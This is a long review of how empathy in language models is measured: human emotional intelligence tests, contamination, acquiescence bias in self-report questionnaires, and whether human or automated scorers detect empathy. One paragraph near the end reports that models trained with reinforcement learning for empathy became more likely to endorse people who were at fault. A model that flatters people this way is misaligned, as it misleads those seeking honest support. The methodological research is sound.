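This is good evidence against applying human personality norms to these models. It doesn't show that the models lack every trait the tests were meant to measure, and Sühr and colleagues say nobody can prove that language models lack personality. The phrase "ontological error" suggests a mistake about what exists, but their results support the weaker claim that interpreting the scores as we would a person's requires new evidence.

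Their argument is also weaker for tasks with right answers. If a system correctly identifies the feelings of 80 out of 100 writers, that result holds whatever population the system belongs to. The argument does apply when someone infers from this score that the system has the general ability the same score would indicate in a person.

Invariance can fail between models too. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so extra legal training can raise a model's average score while the model gets worse at chemistry. An empathy test with 80 messages about grief and 20 about envy would similarly favour a model trained on bereavement counselling.

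### Models on emotional intelligence tests

The human tests closest to cognitive empathy are emotional intelligence tests with right answers. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five such tests to OpenAI's ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Microsoft's Copilot 365 and DeepSeek V3. They ran each test ten times per model in December 2024 and January 2025. All six models are now several generations old.

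| Test | What test-takers choose | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | The emotion someone most likely feels, or its likely cause | 60% | 78% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (Blends) | The two emotions someone feels | 67% | 85% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | The most effective action for someone | 52% | 78% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, Regulation | What they would think in an upsetting situation | 56% | 86% |
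| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, Management | What they would do about a colleague's or client's emotion | 45% | 75% |

Overall, the models averaged 81% and the people 56%. Every model beat the human average on every test, so these six models clearly did better. But the significance tests counted the 60 runs on each test as 60 separate test-takers, although they came from only six models. Ten runs of one model resemble one another much more than ten people do, so the results are weaker evidence about language models in general than the significance tests suggest.

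The size of the models' lead depends on which people supply the human norm. The human averages came from the original validation studies, mostly of students. For another part of their research, Schlegel and colleagues gave the 20-item Management test to 97 other adults, who averaged 54% instead of 45%. Using that average would reduce the models' lead on this test from 30 points to 21.

The questions may also mean different things to people and models. The models' lead was largest, at 30 points, on the two tests that ask people what they themselves would think or do. Someone who knows that brooding is unhelpful may truthfully admit to brooding, and lose points. Schlegel and colleagues say the models were instructed to choose the correct option. These tests may therefore measure habits in people but knowledge in models, which would give the models a higher intercept. The leads of 18 to 26 points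 on the other tests need another explanation.

Schlegel and colleagues also compared which items were easy for people and which were easy for models. Across 105 items, the two groups' success rates correlated at 0.46. The researchers suggest that people and models may use the cues in the text in a similar way. That is possible, but a correlation of 0.46 means that the two sets of rates share only about a fifth of their variation. The models agreed with one another much more closely, at 0.88, though on a different index of agreement. If the test worked the same way for both groups, most items that were hard for people should also have been hard for the models, apart from the effects of chance and of items that nearly every model got right.

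### When a model has seen the test

*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data contain the test items or their answers. The model's score can then reflect memory instead of ability. The paper by Schlegel and colleagues reports no check for this, and journal supplements contain the full item lists for three of the five tests.

Memorised items probably don't explain the whole result. The models' lead was as large on the Regulation test, whose items are under copyright, as on any other test. But copyrighted text can still end up in training data, and the tests differ in too many ways for this comparison to be conclusive.

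Training text about the logic behind the test could also raise a model's score. Every item in the Regulation test offers two helpful ways of thinking, such as acceptance, and two unhelpful ones, such as self-blame. Psychology textbooks list both kinds, so a model trained on such books could choose correctly without using the item's story. A tester could check this by deleting the story and showing only the four options. If accuracy hardly fell, the score would reflect knowledge of the categories more than understanding of the person in the story.

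Whether a model's familiarity with the theory counts as contamination depends on the claim. It doesn't undermine the claim that the model knows about emotions, because someone who learned about emotions from books still knows about them. It does undermine the inference that the model can recognise what a particular person feels from an untidy message. Memorised answers undermine both claims.

One way to detect memorisation is to change an item so that its correct answer changes. One published item asks how Alfonso feels when an unpleasant supervisor leaves, and the natural answer is relief. If the item is rewritten so that the supervisor is kind and Alfonso will miss him, the answer should be sadness. A model that still answers "relief" is probably relying on the published version.

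Comparing scores on old and new items gives an estimate of how much a model's score depends on familiarity with the old ones. Suppose people score 60% on both sets, while a model scores 80% on the old items and 68% on the new ones. The new items are no harder for people, so familiarity probably explains much of the model's 12-point drop. This comparison requires that the new items were not in the model's training data and that people take both versions.

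Schlegel and colleagues showed why that human check is needed. They had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests and gave both versions to 467 people. The overall average was 62% on the originals and 63% on the new versions. But the average rose from 69% to 93% on the short form of the Situational Test of Emotion Management and fell from 68% to 47% on the Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test. Comparing a model's scores on the old and new versions of either test would have mixed the effect of familiarity with the original items with the effect of a change in difficulty.

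### The structure of empathy questionnaires

*Can Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive and Affective Empathy as Humans?* tested whether models' answers have the same structure as human answers. It gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 the Interpersonal Reactivity Index and the Basic Empathy Scale, another questionnaire that covers cognitive and affective empathy. GPT-4's answers formed the same dimensions as human answers, but it scored significantly lower than humans on both kinds of empathy. Llama 3's answers didn't form the same dimensions.

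Finding the same dimensions in GPT-4 and people is evidence of configural invariance, but it doesn't establish that the loadings and intercepts match. GPT-4's lower scores therefore aren't enough to conclude that it has less empathy than people. ChatGPT-4 scored above the human average on all five emotional intelligence tests, so one study would rank it below people and the other above. The studies used different kinds of test, and neither showed that its human norms apply to the model.

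Contamination matters even for a questionnaire with no right answers, because a model that has learned from published research which items belong to which dimension could reproduce that structure. The study also prompted the models to simulate a range of participants. If a model simulates a warm-hearted nurse and then a detached accountant, its answers may form the human dimensions because it has learned how such people tend to describe themselves. That would be evidence of knowledge about human empathy, not of a similar structure in the model's own empathy. Llama 3 may have failed because it had learned less, or because it simulated the participants less convincingly.

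### The case for using human tests anyway

Some researchers report that models' answers do meet psychometric standards. In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and a version of GPT-4, and two Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. They used a 13-item survey about whether Amazon's product recommendations are useful and easy to use, and whether the respondent intends to keep buying. The answers generally met the study's criteria for convergent, discriminant, predictive and external validity, although Llama 2 fell short on convergent validity. The newer models did better than the older ones.

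The models gave nearly the same answers every time, so the researchers had to create variation. They filled in a random answer to one randomly chosen question, then had the model answer the rest one by one, with all the earlier answers in view. If the random answer is strong agreement that recommendations make shopping enjoyable, the most plausible remaining answers are those of a satisfied customer who finds the recommendations useful and will shop at Amazon again. A model that continues text well will therefore produce answers that correlate as human answers do, even though it has never bought anything.

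Li and colleagues define their target as psychological reasoning, which includes accurately mimicking human responses. Their results are reasonable evidence of that skill, but they don't show that the models have attitudes toward Amazon. A similar result on an empathy questionnaire wouldn't show that a model has empathy either.

A better objection to Sühr and colleagues is that human groups often fail strict invariance too. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that words can carry different meanings in different cultures, and Schlegel and colleagues warn that answers their tests count as correct in a Western setting may be wrong elsewhere. Psychologists still use tests across cultures, but they look for items that work differently between groups, remove or adjust them, and make only the comparisons that the remaining evidence supports. Researchers could do the same for AI systems. Comparing averages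 requires only scalar invariance, so insisting on strict invariance for that purpose would be excessive.

This objection shows that a failure of invariance needn't invalidate a comparison, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. Two human groups usually share enough biology and upbringing to make it plausible that a test measures roughly the same property in both, but we can't assume that much about a person and a language model.

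Human-centred standards can also make models look worse than they are. Van Duijn and colleagues note that people often receive practice trials before a test, while models may get none. They add that a model may fail because of the answer format even if it has the relevant ability. A fair comparison should give both groups the same help, and the specification should record what each received.

Many decisions don't require human norms. A charity choosing between two chatbots needs to know which identifies its clients' feelings more accurately, and a ranking may be enough. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can be useful for ranking, although they warn that rankings may be unstable when the models learned from different data. If the charity also wants a human comparison, it can give the same 200 messages to its own counsellors and report both accuracies. This compares performance on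 those messages without assuming that equal scores mean an equal capacity for empathy.

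## Questionnaires in which a model describes itself

A self-report questionnaire has no answer key. When a model agrees with "I would describe myself as a pretty soft-hearted person", the tester has only that answer, and the model may have agreed for reasons unrelated to soft-heartedness. By contrast, a charity can count how many feelings a chatbot identifies correctly, because its clients can say what they felt.

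### Forward and reversed items

On a self-report scale, agreeing with a *forward item* raises the score and agreeing with a *reversed item* lowers it. In the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, "I am often quite touched by things that I see happen" is a forward item, and "Other people's misfortunes do not usually disturb me a great deal" is a reversed item. If answers run from 1 to 5, the tester subtracts each answer to a reversed item from 6, so that a 5 counts as 1, and then averages all the answers.

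Psychologists include both forward and reversed items because some people agree with almost any statement. This is one form of *response bias*, a tendency to choose one end of a scale or one labelled option regardless of the question. Someone who rates every statement 4 averages 4 on a scale of forward items, which looks like high empathy. On a scale with equal numbers of forward and reversed items, the same person averages 3, because a 4 on a reversed item is scored as 2.

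*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that this bias has an effect of around 10% in human surveys. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found a strong bias toward "yes" in some language models and toward "no" in others.

### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer and colleagues describe each answer with one equation:

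answer = midpoint + keying × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

The *keying* is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reversed one. The trait is the respondent's level of the property, in the units of the scale. The bias is added to every answer, and is positive for respondents who tend to agree and negative for those who tend to disagree. The noise is random and mostly averages out over many items.

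On a scale from 1 to 5 the midpoint is 3, so the average answer to forward items should be trait + bias, and the average answer to reversed items should be 6 − trait + bias. The bias moves both averages in the same direction, while the trait moves them in opposite directions. This makes it possible to solve for each:

trait = 3 + (forward average − reversed average) / 2

bias = (forward average + reversed average) / 2 − 3

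Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward items and 3.8 on the reversed ones. It agrees that it is often touched by what it sees and, almost as strongly, that other people's misfortunes don't disturb it. The trait estimate is 3 + 0.4/2 = 3.2, and the bias is 8.0/2 − 3 = 1.0. The score would have been 4.2 with only forward items and 6 − 3.8 = 2.2 with only reversed ones. The same model could therefore look warm or cold depending on which items the scale used.

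Even the corrected 3.2 is easy to misread. A model that answers 4 to everything has an estimated trait of 3 and a bias of 1, so an estimate near the midpoint can mean either a moderate level of the trait or answers that don't depend on the statements. The equation also counts self-flattery as trait, because a respondent who wants to seem kind will agree with the forward items and disagree with the reversed ones, just as a kind respondent would.

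### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues applied the equation to a 300-item personality questionnaire that measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reversed. The researchers compared existing answers from 20,993 people with answers from 56 models. Forty-six were open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and ten were proprietary models from April 2026, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok 4.2. They gave each model one item per conversation, at temperature zero.

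If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who agree more with statements of the trait should agree less with statements of its opposite. Among people, average agreement with the two kinds of statement correlated at −0.69 to −0.82, depending on the trait. Among the models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81, so models that agreed more with one kind also tended to agree more with the other.

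Leaving out noise, the share of variation due to bias under the equation is (1 + correlation) / 2. This gives 81–90% for variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people. Five of the models gave every item the same number, but excluding them only lowered the correlations to between 0.55 and 0.74.

These percentages describe differences between models, not the error in any one model's score. If all 56 models had the same level of agreeableness, even a tiny bias would account for all the variation between them. Meyer and colleagues therefore also estimated the size of each model's bias.

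Among the open-weight models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, larger models had only slightly less bias. The correlation between size and bias was −0.14 to −0.25 and was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased. Their typical bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice the human median on openness and extraversion. Agreeableness is probably the closest of the five traits to empathy, so the result is fairly encouraging for anyone who wants to give an empathy questionnaire to a leading commercial model.

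Bias can also make a poor scale look reliable. Meyer and colleagues added 24 scales and tasks that measure willingness to take risks, some with no reversed items and others balanced, with half their items reversed. On scales with few or no reversed items, the models' Cronbach's alpha was 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally consider good. On balanced scales, agreement between items was about zero, and alpha was sometimes negative. Across the 29 scales and tasks, the proportion of reversed items correlated at −0.95 with the models' consistency, compared with −0.41 for people. A high alpha on an empathy scale with no reversed items is therefore almost no evidence that a model has a consistent level of empathy.

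The researchers checked several other explanations. The pattern persisted across ten ways of presenting the items, including with the answer options in the opposite order. Dropping the reversed items that contain words like "not", which models often handle badly, left the personality results almost unchanged.

### Manufacturing a profile

A tester can change a model's apparent personality by choosing which items to use. Under the equation, scores from forward and reversed items differ by twice the bias, or 2.0 points in the example above. Meyer and colleagues compared the two scores on the 14 scales and tasks that had both kinds of item. The average size of the bias was 0.48 for open-weight models, 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.09 for the average human respondent. Even leading models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 had noticeably different profiles on the two sets of items.

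The human figure comes from averages over many people, which cancel the biases of those who lean in opposite directions. This makes the models look worse than a comparison with individuals would. Meyer and colleagues defend using averages because they also remove noise from the human answers. But a tester who wants to know whether a model is more biased than a typical respondent should use the comparison with the human median.

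The cause of the bias is unknown. Some models leaned toward agreement and others away from it, although training models to please users might be expected to push them all toward agreement. Each model's bias was fairly stable within one type of questionnaire, so it wasn't just noise.

The study tested personality and risk preference, so its percentages may not hold for empathy. The average bias differed even between these two, at 0.30 for personality and 0.51 for risk. Meyer and colleagues suspect that training data contain more about personality tests than about risk scales. Bias on empathy questionnaires could similarly depend on how much has been published about them.

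### How two empathy questionnaires are keyed

The same method could be used on empathy questionnaires that have enough reversed items. *A Multidimensional Approach to Individual Differences in Empathy* (Davis, 1980) marks nine of the 28 items in the Interpersonal Reactivity Index as reversed. Half of the 16 items in the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire are reversed, according to the scoring key in *The impact of theory of mind, stress and professional experience on empathy*, a study of Romanian nurses.

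The last two columns of the table follow from the equation. One shows how much a bias of 1 point would raise the ordinary average score. The other shows the standard error of the corrected trait estimate, assuming the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Scale | Forward items | Reversed items | Error in the ordinary score | Standard error of the trait estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
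| Interpersonal Reactivity Index: empathic concern | 4 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Interpersonal Reactivity Index: perspective taking | 5 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Interpersonal Reactivity Index: fantasy | 5 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Interpersonal Reactivity Index: personal distress | 5 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Toronto Empathy Questionnaire | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.25 |

All five scales could in principle separate trait from bias, because each has at least two reversed items and two that are not reversed. The Toronto questionnaire is best suited to this. Empathic concern is the best of the four subscales of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, but its seven items still give an imprecise estimate for a single model. The other three subscales have only two reversed items each, so one oddly worded item could distort the result.

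A specification must also name the version of the questionnaire, because researchers often remove the reversed items. *Interpersonal reactivity index adaptation among expectant seroconcordant couples with HIV* describes a version for Mozambique that rewords all nine reversed items as forward items to avoid confusion. *Empathy is associated with older adults' social behaviors and verbal emotional expressions* dropped the reversed items from a shortened version after several participants found them confusing. These choices were sensible for the people being interviewed, but neither version could separate trait from bias in a model.

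Reversed items may also measure something slightly different. *The association positive and negative empathy have with depressive symptoms* cites research in which the Toronto questionnaire's forward items reflected compassion and its reversed items reflected callousness. *Validation of the Romanian Version of the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire (TEQ)* also found that the items split by wording, although earlier studies in the review *Empathy* found a single factor. If callousness is more than a lack of compassion, the equation will count some of the difference between them as bias. But response bias could also cause the split, by making answers to similarly worded items more alike. To avoid the problem, Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the order of the answer options on half the items instead of rewording the statements, but they note that this is untested.

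### Eleven models on the Toronto questionnaire

*Heartificial Intelligence* shows why researchers should publish the forward and reversed averages separately. The paper tested 11 models on the Toronto questionnaire between June and November 2024. Their totals ranged from 0 to 14 out of 64, with GPT-4o scoring highest. Psychology undergraduates in an earlier study averaged about 44.5. The paper's finding that models have low affective empathy is based on these totals.

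Under the standard scoring key, any respondent who gives the same answer to all 16 items scores 32. Yet five of the models scored 0, which requires answering "never" to every forward item and "always" to every reversed one. One of the five was TinyLlama 1.1B, which scored 24% on a multiple-choice test of emotion understanding. A model that weak is unlikely to have correctly distinguished the forward items from the reversed ones across all 16.

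A simpler explanation is that some models answered "never" to every item and no items were reverse-scored, or that refusals were scored as zero. The paper's main text describes the total as the sum of the answers and doesn't give separate averages for the two kinds of item, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

The low totals could also accurately reflect what some models said about themselves. A model trained to deny having feelings might answer "never" to "When someone else is feeling excited, I tend to get excited too", and "always" to the statement that other people's misfortunes don't disturb it. It would score very low without any response bias. Balancing the items doesn't help here, because the model is responding to their content.

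### One component behind 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, found signs of this problem on a much larger scale. They gave 50 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Pro, 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, values, emotion regulation and well-being. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and then used *principal component analysis*, in which the first component is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance, and the second for 12.0%.

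The score from the Interpersonal Reactivity Index correlated with the first component at 0.946, ignoring the sign, so the component accounts for about 89% of the variation between models in that score. The component correlated almost as strongly with scores from questionnaires on difficulty in regulating emotions (0.930) and on giving socially desirable answers (0.910). The researchers weighted the items according to patterns in the models' own answers, so these aren't the usual scores. Even so, the results suggest that the empathy questionnaire measured very little about these models that questionnaires on other subjects didn't also measure.

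The component could be a response bias, but it can't be only a general tendency to agree. Models that scored higher on the component agreed more that their emotions feel overwhelming when they are upset (a correlation of 0.82), but agreed less that they usually stay calm when things go badly (−0.65). A tendency to agree would, by itself, have raised both answers. The study didn't estimate each model's directional bias, however, so that bias may still be part of the component.

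The researchers think the component partly reflects *experiential self-attribution*, meaning how readily a model endorses statements that it has feelings, sensations and other experiences. To test this, they asked the models to answer as a typical human would. The variance between models fell by about 61% on a typical item. The 20 items with the largest relative drops, out of 1,312, included statements about being compassionate, feeling little sympathy, and almost feeling the pain of someone close. Apparently, the models differed much more in whether they claimed empathy for themselves than in how they answered for a typical human. The researchers acknowledge that the instruction may also have encouraged conventional answers.

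Human ratings of 289 items provide further support. Items about inner life tended to correlate positively with the component, and items that would make a respondent look good tended to correlate negatively. But the six rated properties explained only 22.1% of the variation in these correlations.

Whether the component is a trait depends on how stable it is. The models seem to respond consistently under one prompt, since their average answers to 35 items that appeared in two different questionnaires correlated at 0.915. But when the researchers asked the models to answer as themselves, using whatever in their processing resembled the human experience, the pattern changed considerably, and the ranking on a related score correlated with the original ranking at only 0.482. Even a perfectly stable willingness to claim feelings would be a different trait from empathy, because a model that denies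 having feelings may still recognise that a writer is lonely.

Training could have produced the component whether it is a trait or a bias. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest it came from developers training models to give socially agreeable answers and not to present themselves as human. However, scores on the component differed widely between models from the same company. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.34, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54. If training caused these differences, the companies probably didn't intend all of them. Researchers could test whether training produced the component by giving the questionnaires to saved copies of an open model from successive stages of its training and checking when the component appears.

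## Checking whether the scorer can detect empathy

A questionnaire has a key for converting ticked boxes into a number, but a free-text reply needs a scorer. This may be a panel of people, a *classifier* (a program trained on labelled examples to assign categories) or a language model instructed to act as a judge. Any of these can miss empathy or respond to something else in the text, so researchers need to test the scorer before relying on its scores.

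### What agreement statistics measure

Researchers usually check a scorer by having a second one rate the same replies and seeing how well the two agree. The raw percentage of agreement can mislead. Suppose two raters each call 90 of 100 replies "empathic", and they give the same label to 90 of the replies. Two raters who picked their 90 at random would still agree on about 82. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

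kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For these raters, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

On a rating scale, a *weighted* kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In the usual version, a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. *Krippendorff's alpha*, a different index from Cronbach's alpha, extends the idea to any number of raters.

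Some studies instead treat expert ratings as the truth and report F1, an accuracy score that combines missed cases and false alarms. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can mislead, because F1 counts a near miss as a complete error and guessing earns a lower F1 on a scale with more categories. The study's three experts averaged an F1 of 63.9 out of 100 on a three-point scale and 32.0 on a seven-point scale, yet their average kappa was higher on the seven-point scale (0.60 against 0.46).

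Agreement statistics cannot show that raters agree about the right thing. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, describes a study by Matz and colleagues in which people and ChatGPT read transcripts of speed dates and judged romantic attraction. The raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.21 to 0.35, but at only about 0.12 with whether the couples had exchanged contact details. Both people and ChatGPT treated negation as a sign of rejection, although it weakly predicted attraction in these transcripts. Adding more raters who made the same mistake would have made the average score more stable but no more accurate. Similarly, two raters of empathy could agree because they both mistake "I'm so sorry" for understanding.

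### The EPITOME scheme

Scorers also need a definition of what to look for. Many studies use EPITOME, a scheme that *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020) introduced for online peer support. EPITOME divides expressed empathy into three mechanisms, and coders record each as absent (0), weak (1) or strong (2). The table's examples are invented replies to the writer whose brother has moved to Toronto. The last column gives the median weighted kappa between pairs of experts in Kumar and colleagues' study.

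| Mechanism | What the reply does | Example | Expert agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional Reactions | Expresses warmth, compassion or concern | "I'm so sorry. I really feel for you." | 0.53 |
| Interpretations | Communicates an understanding of feelings and experiences inferred from the post | "You're lonely without him." | 0.29 |
| Explorations | Asks about feelings and experiences that the post doesn't state | "What has it been like since he left?" | 0.76 |

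Emotional Reactions correspond roughly to the affective side of expressed empathy, and Interpretations, which communicate understanding, to the cognitive side. Experts agreed most on Explorations, probably because questions are easy to spot, and much less on Interpretations.

Another weakness of the original labels is that they came from crowd workers with up to an hour of training, and only one worker labelled each reply. In the 50 exchanges that Kumar and colleagues re-examined, the crowd workers found strong Interpretations in 50% and the experts in 20%. A classifier trained on the original labels will learn the crowd workers' more generous standard.

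A classifier may also score a reply without using the support seeker's message. Lahnala and colleagues cite research in which models that predict empathy levels tended to do this. Such a scorer could recognise that "You're lonely without him" has the form of an interpretation, but could not tell whether it fits what the support seeker wrote.

### A positive control for three scorers

A *positive control* checks that an instrument registers a difference already known to be there. Holding a smoking match under a smoke alarm is an example. In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) applied this check to every scorer in a study of empathy in language models before interpreting any other result.

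The study used three small models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each replied to 40 emotional prompts, mostly from people seeking support, and to a set of neutral prompts. Three automated scorers rated the replies separately for affective and cognitive empathy. Two were language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Moonshot AI's moonshot-v1-128k, which scored from 1 to 7. The third was a classifier that Jisun had retrained on EPITOME labels. It gave each reply an expected level from 0 to 2 for Emotional Reactions, used as the affective score, and another for Interpretations, used as the cognitive score.

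A working scorer should rate replies to emotional prompts higher than replies to neutral ones. All three scorers did this on affective empathy for every model. The average ratings differed by at least 2.6 standard deviations, so a random reply to an emotional prompt would outscore a random reply to a neutral one at least about 97% of the time. The two judges also agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70 to 0.84.

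The classifier receives both the prompt and the reply, so it could have passed by recognising an emotional prompt. Jisun replaced every prompt with the same placeholder and scored the replies again. The affective difference hardly changed, so the classifier was responding to the replies.

The results for cognitive empathy were much less consistent. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between replies to emotional and neutral prompts, and then the agreement between the two judges.

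| Model that wrote the replies | GPT-4o | Moonshot | Classifier | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.65 | −0.06 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.68 | 1.53 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.25 | 0.36 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

GPT-4o's scores showed a large difference for every model, while Moonshot's showed a clear one only for Gemma. The classifier's scores showed a moderate difference for Llama and Gemma and none for Qwen. A researcher using only GPT-4o would have concluded that cognitive empathy was as easy to score as affective empathy.

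Emotional and neutral prompts differ in too many ways for the control to establish which judge was right. GPT-4o may have detected understanding that Moonshot missed, or it may have given higher scores for warmth. The scale ran from no understanding to deep understanding, so Moonshot may also have given high scores to well-informed answers to factual questions.

Jisun therefore ran a finer control on the classifier, using 16 pairs of replies to emotional prompts. Both replies in a pair began and ended with the same warm sentences. In the middle, one named the person's particular experience and the other acknowledged it only in general terms. The classifier gave the more specific reply a higher cognitive score in 11 of the 16 pairs. The average difference was 0.12 on the scale from 0 to 2 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.16).

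The classifier's errors help explain this result. It assigned the correct level of Interpretations to 82% of 617 test replies, but it never chose the middle level, because only 23 replies belonged there and missing them all barely lowered its accuracy. It effectively distinguished only "none" from "strong", which makes it poorly suited to detecting small differences in understanding.

Six volunteers did no better when they compared pairs of replies that Jisun had written to differ in either warmth or understanding. Not counting answers of "same", the warmer reply was chosen in 23 of 42 judgments and the more understanding one in 21 of 47. Both results are close to chance, so the panel failed its calibration. Jisun also showed the volunteers replies from Qwen before and after an attempt to make them more empathic, but treated the volunteers' answers as uninformative.

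These failures have more than one possible explanation. A positive control needs a real difference to detect, and the pairs may not have differed in the way Jisun intended, since one person wrote them according to one idea of warmth and understanding. The volunteers may also have been careless. With sixteen pairs, the experiment would detect a true difference as large as the one observed only about three times in ten. Jisun's results don't prove that the scorers can't detect understanding, but they do mean that nobody has shown these scorers to be sensitive enough.

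### Why a flat score can be uninformative

If a developer changes a model and its cognitive empathy score stays flat, either the model's empathy stayed the same or the scorer couldn't detect the change. A bathroom scale that displays whole kilograms, for example, will usually show no change after someone eats an apple. Only a positive control, which tests the scorer on known differences of about the expected size, can distinguish between the two explanations.

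If the score changes, the scorer can respond to something, although the researcher still has to establish what. A flat score could mean that there was no effect or that the scorer can't detect one. Jisun therefore describes the flat cognitive results as "unmeasurable", not as evidence of no effect.

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) describes a harmful change that two standard tests missed and a more specific test found. It examined models trained with reinforcement learning for empathy. Several became more likely to endorse people who were at fault in the situations they described, by 0.06 to 0.25 on a scale where 1 means endorsing every such person. Yet scores on a standard measure of emotional validation did not rise. That measure counted most warm replies as validating even when they told people that they were at fault, so it could not distinguish comfort from endorsement. Scores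 on EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence, showed no pattern, and chance differences between training runs were larger than any difference between groups.

### When one component raises the rating of another

A scorer can also be sensitive to the wrong component. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied cognitive and affective empathy separately in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. They instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show a minimal, medium or maximal amount of each, which gave nine combinations. Fifty-seven people talked with all nine versions and rated each on scales from 1 to 7. Another 58 people did the same with versions that varied in warmth and competence.

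The table shows how much the average rating rose when the instruction went from minimal to maximal.

| Instruction that changed | Rated cognitive empathy | Rated affective empathy | Rated warmth | Rated competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy | 0.31 | Not significant | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Affective empathy | 0.46 | 0.90 | 1.31 | Not significant |
| Warmth | 1.33 | 1.68 | 2.83 | 0.40 |
| Competence | 1.02 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 2.97 |

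Asking for more affective empathy raised ratings of cognitive empathy by 0.46 points, while asking for more cognitive empathy raised them by only 0.31. The difference could be due to chance, but the ratings clearly depended on more than cognitive empathy. Asking for more cognitive empathy had its largest effect on ratings of competence. In the other group, a friendlier chatbot also seemed much better at understanding people.

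The raters may not be entirely at fault, because Gemini's replies may have addressed people's situations more closely when it was told to share their feelings, and so communicated more understanding. Kadambi and colleagues didn't have independent coders check for this. The "maximal" instructions for different qualities may also have differed in strength. Still, a researcher using this procedure couldn't treat the two ratings as measures of separate abilities, so the procedure would fail a test of discriminant validity.

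Expert ratings can overlap too. In Kumar and colleagues' study, experts rated whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen, along with three other qualities. For eight of the nine ratings, a standard index of overlap exceeded 10, which normally means that the other eight ratings account for more than 90% of the variation in that rating. The nine scores therefore contain much less information than nine independent ratings would.

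### Separating substance from warmth

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* uses a set of paired replies, the Empathy Preference Benchmark, to test whether automated scorers can detect more than obvious signs of empathy. For each of about 1,000 cases, GPT-4o wrote an empathetic and a non-empathetic reply with similar practical content, and a smaller model wrote a short neutral reply. The median of several people's ratings determined which reply in each pair counted as more empathic, and the researchers checked how often each scorer chose that reply.

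| Scorer | Empathetic reply against short neutral reply | Empathetic reply against matched reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.7% | 59.7% |
| Classifier trained on empathy ratings | 90.7% | 60.7% |
| Automated warmth score | 11.7% | 50.7% |

The language models almost always matched the human ordering when one reply was short and had no emotional content, but only 57% to 60% of the time when the replies had similar length and content. On everyday problems without a correct answer, where empathy probably matters most, GPT-4o matched it 50.3% of the time. Averaging the two kinds of comparison gives GPT-4o a score of 78%, which hides the difference between them. A benchmark should therefore report easy and difficult pairs separately.

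The warmth score comes from an older language model, GPT-2, and reflects how much more probable a text is in a warm context than in a cold one. "OK." scored 0.153, while a reply that expressed sympathy and offered to listen scored 0.091. The scores differed from people's judgments on most of the easy pairs, probably because short texts tend to score higher.

The low figures for matched pairs don't necessarily mean that the language models judged badly. The researchers found that people use the rating scale differently but tend to agree about which of two replies to the same question is more empathic. However, no participant rated both replies in a pair. Each human ordering therefore compares the median ratings of two different small groups, and a strict group could reverse the order. The researchers also counted near-ties as disagreements. We can't tell how far 60% is below the achievable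 maximum without knowing how often a second human panel would reproduce the orderings.

Readers could reasonably disagree with how one published pair of replies is labelled. The replies are to someone who has packed all the kitchen utensils and can't eat a takeaway meal. The supposedly non-empathetic one begins, "These things happen to everyone", which some people would find reassuring. In Kumar and colleagues' study, a supporter similarly wrote that everyone wishes things were different. The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as commonplace. Of four crowd workers, one agreed with the experts, one called it validating, one thought it showed understanding and one thought it encouraged the person to say more.

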